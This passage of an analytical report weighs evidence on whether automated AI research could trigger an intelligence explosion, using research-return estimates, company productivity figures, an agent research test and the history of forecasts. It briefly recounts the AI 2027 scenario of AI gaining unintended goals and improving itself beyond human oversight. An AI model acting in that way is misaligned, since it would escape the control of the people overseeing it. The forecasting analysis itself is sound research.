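The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors compared progress in several fields with the research effort behind it. According to a summary by Chan and colleagues, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needed much more research labour over time to keep progressing at the same rate. The most famous example is Moore's law. The research effort needed for each doubling of chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so research productivity halved about every ten years.

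Falling productivity doesn't show whether r is above 1. Chip density grew at a continuous rate of about 35% a year while effort per doubling grew at about 7%, which gives an r of about 5. For the whole US economy, Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold, or about 7% a year. Income per head grew by around 1.7% a year, so a rough calculation suggests an r of about a quarter. Effort grew at nearly the same rate in both cases but r was very different, so a forecaster can't borrow a value of r from another field.

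The figure for chips is also too high for a case in which only labour grows, because Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as researchers.

### Estimates for AI software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating how research effort turns into ideas and applies them to cases ranging from economy-wide productivity to software. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), the survey's results allow for returns high enough for a singularity, but the evidence is imperfect and varies between fields.

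Poor data are a large part of the problem. Chess programs have ratings from many years, but researchers have only an average rate of improvement for most AI software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used a method from the survey that works with a single average. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for the number of researchers.

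The central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval was 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, and 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two fields, so the data are compatible with either fading or accelerating progress.

Counting a field's papers misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. But if Ho and Whitfill had added all the papers on computer vision, they would have counted much research that has nothing to do with language.

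They therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Each year, the company's computing budget grew about 3.7-fold, its staff grew about 2.3-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. If computing power counts for two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third, these figures give an r of about 0.95. This method has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities. Universities' research inputs have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r.

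Both methods estimate the return, r, when labour and computing power grow together. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of chips stays fixed. If labour counts for one-third of research effort, a 1% increase in labour adds only about 0.33% to that effort, and every estimate of r falls to a third of its value. Ho and Whitfill point out that this puts all their central estimates below 1.

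The result also depends on how fast software has improved, and published estimates differ widely. The table combines Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's inputs with five estimates listed in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The three lowest cover only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training a language model.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | r with computing power fixed |
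|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 3-fold | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.66 |

Depending on the estimate used, r ranges from well below 1 to well above it, but every value in the last column is below 1. That column assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between labour and computing power. If labour can replace experiments more easily than that, the penalty for a fixed stock of chips is smaller, and in the long run it disappears.

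Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that fixed computing power would limit progress less. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, and that better algorithms could keep reducing the computing power needed for experiments and training runs.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution directly. They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in that time. If computing and labor replace each other easily, the companies should have used far more computing power per employee as a result.

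The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so when the relative price of computing halved, companies used about six times as much of it per employee. With an elasticity this high, a large automated workforce could keep making progress on a fixed stock of chips, provided r is above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then tried another specification, in which researchers learn mainly from experiments close in size to the best current models. As those models grow, the price of an experiment can rise even while computing gets cheaper.

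An invented example shows how the same behaviour can imply the opposite conclusion. The price of computing halves relative to wages, a company uses six times as much computing per employee, and its best models grow tenfold. An experiment at that scale now costs five times as much relative to wages, and the company runs 40% fewer of them per employee. The number of experiments fell much less than their price rose, so the elasticity is only about 0.3, and the company behaves as if it had no good replacement for large experiments.

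Whitfill and Wu's estimate for this specification was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved, so that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible.

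One statistical result favors the second specification. If the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not have changed the elasticity, but the elasticity fell from 2.58 to about zero.

However, the second specification depends more heavily on a poorly supported assumption about the data. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research at a third of its spending on computing for training, and applied this ratio to every company and year. In the second specification, this implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although the regression is supposed to measure how companies adjust that number. Epoch AI later estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, which suggests the ratio was too low. The error would not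 matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

These 27 observations can't settle the matter. More useful evidence would show whether results from small experiments hold for large models. Researchers can predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but some algorithms bring large gains only at large scale.

### The forecast that Chan and colleagues draw

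Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, use these studies to assess whether automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They discuss four frictions:

- diminishing returns, because good ideas run out and researchers duplicate one another's work
- limits on computing power and data
- tasks that remain hard to automate
- slow processes, such as training runs that take three months or more.

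They have numbers only for diminishing returns. Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up within about a year and a half of full automation assumes that r stays at the levels Ho and Whitfill found and that nothing else limits the speed-up. The next table repeats the calculation with other values of r from the published range, keeping their β of 1.01 and first doubling time of 4.5 months.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
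|---|---|
| 1.07 | about 7 years |
| 1.2 | 31 months |
| 1.39 (Chan and colleagues' average) | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 9 months |
| 3.2 | 5 months |

If r is below 1, progress never speeds up in this way. The figure of a year and a half is therefore one point in a very wide range, even before accounting for the other frictions.

There is less evidence on the other frictions. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 there will be too little internet text to support even today's rate of progress. Models depend less on human text in mathematics and coding, where they can learn from whether their own attempts succeed. AI research has many tasks of this kind, whereas progress in biology may have to wait for slower and more expensive tests.

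Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is possible and deserves urgent preparation. They also say that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold needed to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They base this assessment on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so it isn't independent evidence.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

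In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers or more chips. In the version of their model that they fit to data, this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- the return to research
- the proportional gain in research effort from more capable AI
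- the proportional gain in capability from more efficient software.

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. These figures imply that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had increased its research effort by at least 15%.

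No study has measured that gain, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from model scores and a survey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the benefits of AI to engineers were still unclear. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey Anthropic's technical staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

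The true figure may be well below 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be 2% to 4% a point. Total research effort also rises less than staff productivity, because research depends on computing power too.

Other changes to the inputs would reverse the conclusion. With a return to research of 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold falls to about 8%. An average over 16 points can also understate the recent gain per point. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four points, the latest models would be adding about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

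### What the companies report

The figures in the table come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have not checked them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and Chan and colleagues collect most of them. The figure for OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which Fortune (2026) quotes.

| Company and measure | Earlier | Later |
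|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code written by AI | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic: research and development work AI completes with only high-level supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Anthropic: code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024 level) | about 8, second quarter of 2026 |
| Anthropic: how often AI made a better research decision than a person | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
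| OpenAI: share of research computing used by internal coding agents | 1 (six months earlier) | 100, July 2026 |
| OpenAI: agent workdays for each human workday | not given | 3.1, mid-August 2026 |

These numbers show that companies now use AI in much of their research and that its use is growing quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how much faster the research goes. An engineer who merges eight times as much code has not necessarily made eight times as much progress, especially if the code is longer or less important. Faster coding has also moved the bottleneck to review at Anthropic, where people now have trouble checking all the code that Claude writes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

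OpenAI's figure of 3.1 measures agents' effort, not their results. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents had taken on more work in every phase of research since January but still rarely did high-level planning. People had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

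Anthropic published a more relevant finding in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report released in September 2026. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress caused by AI. This is compatible with METR's central estimates for the company, which imply that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. But at the top of METR's interval, AI would have more than doubled the pace.

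Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean a roughly 40-fold gain and considers that estimate far too high. Its author guesses that speeding up research labour fivefold would be enough to double progress.

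If progress rises as a fixed power of research labour, a fourfold gain in labour would make progress 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast on Redwood Research's. With the λ of 1.40 that Chan and colleagues use, it would make progress seven times as fast. Nobody inside the companies has reported a speed-up close to that. Ho and Whitfill accept that their data can't determine λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio, r, is more reliable. But the calculation of a tenfold speed-up in 17 months uses both values, so errors in λ affect the date even if r is correct.

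### An independent test of open-ended research

Most tests of AI research give the system a number to improve, such as the speed of a training program. Agents have beaten human experts on several such tasks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) aimed to test research that also requires choosing the hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle the question.

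Submitting AI-written papers to conferences is one way to measure how far research has been automated, and a few have been accepted. But acceptance depends heavily on chance. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same papers, the results suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

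Kirgis and colleagues instead found two teams with unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. They gave an agent the main research question of each paper but not its findings. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing credit and full web access. The two teams then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 from human reviewers. The agents had proposed directions similar to those of the human authors, then rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the budget for model use. AI reviewers that the agents consulted pointed out many of the same problems as the human reviewers, but the agents mostly responded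 by adding caveats to their findings.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore less likely to be due to a single model or set of tools.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Stronger models have come out since, so the result could be out of date. But the result fits OpenAI's report that agents rarely do high-level planning. It also suggests why AI could write most of a company's code without making its research several times as fast.

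### The causal approach also extrapolates

The values of r come from research done mostly by people, with computing power that grew several-fold a year. Using them to forecast an intelligence explosion means assuming that they will still hold when machines do the research on a fixed stock of chips. That assumption is an extrapolation, as it is for λ.

Estimating r is especially similar to curve-fitting, because the usual method divides the slope of one trend line by the slope of another. The resulting estimate is exact only under steady growth, which an intelligence explosion would end.

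Past data may also give software credit for gains that depended on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Suppose both start at 1 and rise to 100. Capability rises to 10,000, and an economist who divides it by T finds a 100-fold gain from software. But if T had stayed at 1, the same algorithms would have added nothing. Real algorithms aren't this dependent on scale, but any dependence of this kind makes the historical r too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

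Some of the parameters needed for a forecast may have no historical data. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 1% improvement in AI technology reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. Data from a time when people did all the tasks can't be used to estimate μ. Machines might also run out of ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues say that agents working alone on algorithms have often made quick gains that soon tailed off.

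The assumptions behind a causal forecast are easier to check than those behind an extended trend line. Anyone who extends METR's chart implicitly assumes that every cause of the trend will continue. A forecaster who uses r has to specify what happens to labour, chips and the difficulty of finding ideas, which is how Ho and Whitfill could see that a fixed stock of chips might cut their own estimates by two-thirds. This mainly helps people find errors, and doesn't make the resulting forecast accurate.

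Cunningham and colleagues have a stronger reply, which is to extrapolate less. Their condition requires only the gain in research effort from slightly better AI, not a complete account of how people, machines and experiments combine. Companies could measure that gain again with every new model. A forecaster would then have to assume only that the next model will resemble the current one, rather than that patterns from decades of human research will hold under full automation.

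Such a measurement would still describe only the present. Suppose a program has two parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Rapid progress on that part could look like the start of an explosion, but the whole program can never become more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts and think they are very likely.

### Experiments and the most useful measurements

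Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical work on existing data will add little, and that researchers should run experiments. A company could randomly assign research teams different computing budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still help in large ones. Other experiments could separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

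A reader of Ho and Whitfill's article on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that such experiments would reveal much that machine-learning research had not already covered, and preferred to study the obstacles to automation directly, such as AI's difficulty in learning from few examples. Ho and Whitfill admit that experiments at the scale of the best models need so much computing power that very few organisations could run them.

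As an easier alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour a team receives, since companies can add or remove it more easily than human staff. They also suggest an even easier method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If managers thought that doubling staff alone would achieve little, that would support Whitfill and Wu's second specification. Managers' guesses could be wrong, but they would be based on experience that no public dataset contains.

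Nobody has measured how a better model affects research output, and this measurement would help most in judging whether AI can accelerate its own development. A company could give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their results after a few months. Experienced researchers would have to judge the results, ideally without knowing which model each team had used, because counting lines of code would not be enough.

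It would also help to know what share of research spending goes on running AI systems to do research. In one version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the gain in research effort per index point equals this share multiplied by a factor of between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, and with the lower factor even the whole budget would fall just short. No company has published the share, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the computing used by coding agents suggests that the share is changing too quickly for old estimates to be useful.

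The next question is whether small experiments are a good guide to large models, since the answer could determine whether r is above or below 1 when the number of chips is fixed. Better records of the computing power used to train models since 2024 would narrow the estimates of software progress, which now range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year.

AI companies hold nearly all of these data. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

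## Failed predictions and expert dates

In 1965 I. J. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly human abilities in all areas, would arrive in 2010. By 1999 he had changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

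Vinge's window, 2005 to 2030, is still open. In his notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept to the same schedule and called a singularity the most likely outcome short of catastrophe. He noted that computing hardware still seemed to be on the path Moravec had projected. That checked only one of his assumptions. In 1993 he had expected the software to be tricky and to need many false starts, so that thinking machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

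Kurzweil predicts a singularity in 2045, and he told Science Friday in 2024 that he was sticking with that date. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his reasoning. He projected that in the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy about 10^17 calculations per second, and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines would then perform about 10^26 calculations per second, which is his estimate for all human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy that much, and a year's new machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains. Kurzweil chose the later date because he judged the earlier milestone too small a change to count as the singularity.

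As AI Impacts points out, nothing in the calculation justifies a threshold of a billion. If computing power per dollar grew at a steady rate between 2032 and 2045, a threshold of a thousand would bring the predicted date forward to about 2036. Kurzweil argues separately that brain science is advancing exponentially and will supply the software, but he doesn't compare its pace with that of hardware.

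### What a missed date refutes

A dated forecast combines a mechanism with assumptions about timing. Good's mechanism was that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, and his date assumed that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine within 35 years. That assumption proved false, but the mechanism went untested because no one had built such a machine by the end of the century.

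A miss can still count against a mechanism that made the event likely by the date. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to the claim that AI improving AI will cause a singularity at some point, and suppose nothing else could cause one. If the claim implied a 30% chance of a singularity by a certain date, then an uneventful date had a probability of 70% if the claim was true and 100% if it was false. After the miss, belief in the claim should be

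(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 41%.

If the claim implied a 95% chance, the 0.7 becomes 0.05 and belief in the claim falls to about 5%. The table also shows the effect of repeated misses, assuming the claim gives each new period the same chance.

| Chance the mechanism implied for each period | Belief after one miss | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 45% | 37% |
| 30% | 41% | 33% | 14% |
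| 50% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 95% | 5% | 0.2% | practically zero |

The same arithmetic shows how much a missed date should lower confidence in the mechanism and how much in the timing. Suppose a singularity by the date required both the mechanism, given a 50% chance of being real, and a separate timing assumption, such as that hardware was the only obstacle. If the timing assumption started at 30%, the miss lowers it to 18% and the mechanism to 41%. If the timing assumption started at 95%, the miss lowers it only to 90% but lowers the mechanism to about 5%. A miss therefore counts more against the mechanism the more firmly the mechanism implied the date, so two people can reasonably draw different lessons from the same uneventful year. For someone who takes Vinge's "surprised" to mean a 90% chance by the end of 2030 if the mechanism is real, an uneventful 2030 would cut belief in the mechanism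 from 50% to 9%. Someone who had allowed centuries, as Chalmers did, would hardly need to change their mind.

Critics of singularity forecasts rightly complain that the claim risks becoming untestable if believers can always move the date. The last column of the table shows how far confidence should fall as predicted dates pass. Someone who gave each of five periods a 30% chance and is still at 50% after all five has ignored the evidence. Forecasters who never attached a probability to any date can't be tested this way. Repeated misses also count against the forecasters' judgement, and so to some extent against their confidence in the mechanism.

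Forecasters can sometimes push back a predicted date without being evasive, though. If AI depended on a discovery with a 3.5% chance of happening in any given year, the median wait would be about twenty years, and it would still be about twenty years after a decade without the discovery. But a forecaster who believed this should say so at the start and give a wide range of dates.

### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

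*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of past AI predictions. It uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, which two researchers had compiled by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which the forecaster saw a 50% chance of human-level AI, or the median of a survey. If a forecaster gave a date only for superintelligence or for some partial form of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

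The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Experts often disagreed, and their predictions looked just like those of journalists, writers and amateurs. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala treat the clustering as weak evidence that experts prefer dates in this range. One popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass the forecaster during their career.

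Another popular explanation, the Maes–Garreau law, did worse when tested against AI predictions. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had predicted that people would upload their minds to computers, and noticed that each had chosen a date around their own seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the law in 2007: forecasters put a hoped-for technology at the latest date that would still fall within their own lifetime. Of the 55 AI predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. Maes may have been right about her colleagues' predictions of uploading, but the law fails as a general account of AI forecasts.

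The poor record is unsurprising. Experts judge best when a problem recurs and they soon learn whether they were right, and nobody predicting the first human-level AI gets that feedback. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, a large amount of known work, from insight, which requires new ideas. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take, but mathematicians rarely say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. Many forecasters who argued from hardware treated AI as grind without showing that it needed no new ideas.

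Armstrong's later study, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five famous cases, including Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. This favours stating a causal model over trusting an expert's sense of the date, though any particular model may still be wrong.

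The database has weaknesses. It contains only 15 failed predictions, and one person converted all the predictions into years. More importantly for the singularity, the predictions are about human-level AI, which Muehlhauser and Salamon treat as a separate event from the explosion that may follow. The missed dates can't show that human-level AI fails to accelerate progress, because no such AI had been built.

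### Forecasts that were too slow

Since 2025, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected in six months tended to take between six and eighteen.

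The Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey question about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the set contained only 15 problems, and the four best earlier models had together solved three, so solving five was a smaller advance than it appears from the percentages.

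AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website that grades prominent predictions, seems to contradict Todd. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site chooses the most attention-grabbing claims and counts a near miss as a miss. It also marked as a miss the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. Anthropic's own figure had passed 80% by May 2026, so the prediction wasn't wildly wrong, although that figure is late and covers only one company.

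These results concern tests and products a year or two away, so they don't vindicate Good's date or confirm Kurzweil's. But they are evidence against the idea that AI forecasters always expect too much too soon. Someone who moved every expert's date later to correct for past optimism would have been less accurate than the experts over this period.

### Testing a mechanism before its date

A causal claim about the singularity can be tested long before any predicted date, because the parameters of its mechanism can turn out to be wrong. If AI companies found that r was well below 1 with a fixed stock of chips, or that a better model hardly increased research output, an explosion driven by software alone would become much less likely, whatever year its supporters had named. But this is a test only if supporters say in advance which measurements would count against the claim.

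Todd's own forecast shows that a prediction can be right about what drives progress but wrong about the timing. In March 2025 he argued that four sources of progress would all keep working through 2028: training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think, and building better software around them. So far they have. He also wrote down what the trend would imply for the end of 2026 if it continued, and those numbers were too low.

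Vinge's essay also listed signs of an approaching singularity. He expected machines to replace people in increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster, though he admitted that his impression of the second might only reflect his own ageing imagination. He gave no number for either sign, so almost any course of events could fit them.

Later forecasting models add assumptions that could be false but that people can check early. Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with the brain by the number of operations each performs. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a system like the brain, added expected improvements in algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. According to the AI Futures Project, her successors also modelled how automated research would speed up progress.

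*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors, is the best-known forecast of this kind. In the scenario, AI agents develop by the end of 2027 into a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend. At the start of that year, AI can carry out research tasks under human direction. It then runs open-ended research on its own, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow.

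The first stage looks roughly on schedule, at least by OpenAI's account of its automated research intern. As far as outsiders could tell, the second had not begun by late 2026. Both agent-written papers in Kirgis and colleagues' test had failed, and Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The scenario seems right so far, but the existing trend would also have predicted the first stage. The scenario's distinctive claim, that progress would accelerate steeply during 2027, remains untested.

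The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, keeps revising its dates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier. The project's original model forecast when an "automated coder" would exist, defined as an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Forecasters can check for this milestone before any superintelligence appears. But the model used METR's time horizons to estimate the computing an automated coder would need, so the uncertainty in those measurements also affected its forecasts.

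### What the expert panel's dates measure

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in April and May 2026. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful mental tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did, the median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

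The 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive this century. Without that assumption, multiplying the medians gives a rough estimate of a 40% chance by 2050 and even odds by the late 2050s. The question also asks what other panellists will think, which isn't quite the same as whether AGI will exist. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had already revised its account of an earlier scenario question after readers found an error in how it handled predictions about panellists' views.

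Panellists take the exercise seriously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers. But effort can't make up for the missing feedback. A 2015 study found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That is evidence of skill over months, but 2047 is two decades away.

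The same survey shows how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Respondents predicted the length of the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The three groups' median forecasts were between 3 and 3.5 hours, about twice the figure when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

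None of these questions is directly about an acceleration. AI could speed up AI research while remaining poor at law or accounting, so an explosion might begin before AGI as the institute defines it. But a full intelligence explosion would presumably produce AGI within a year or two. The median expert's answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and therefore at most about a 20% chance of a full explosion by 2037.

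In a question closer to a singularity in the broad sense, the panel rated AI's likely effect by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance. The top level is comparable to the rise of humans, which is also Vinge's comparison. Experts gave that level a probability of 11% on average, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. They thought the most likely outcome was an effect like electricity's, two levels lower. So a typical panellist considers a singularity by 2040 unlikely but takes the possibility seriously.

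### Researchers on the mechanism

Interviewers can ask why someone expects an acceleration, which a median date doesn't show. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data.

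Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having the ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought a machine could easily generate ideas but would have difficulty recognising the few good ones. One doctoral student said that even experts with decades of experience struggle to do this.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said they had watched objections to rapid progress fail year after year. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and some participants noted that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. Researchers who expect rapid progress also tend to leave universities for the companies. All these explanations could be true at once, so we can't tell from the split alone which side is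 right.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 took part. They chose many of the invitees for having published on related subjects or through personal contacts, so the proportions can't represent AI researchers in general. The definition of an intelligence explosion was also loose. Participants heard that each generation of AI would develop the next "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth, but someone could accept the first claim and reject the second.

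The most useful part of the study is perhaps its list of what would change participants' minds. One company researcher planned by METR's chart, assuming a doubling every four months and guessing that a 40-hour horizon was five doublings away. This simple extrapolation gives a date in spring 2027. A doctoral student wanted to see AI propose a new way of training models and prove that it works on a model with 30 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and expected AI to reach milestones like this within a year or two. A researcher at a large technology company would take an explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not trained on. A researcher at a non-profit preferred to measure directly how much AI speeds up work inside the leading companies.
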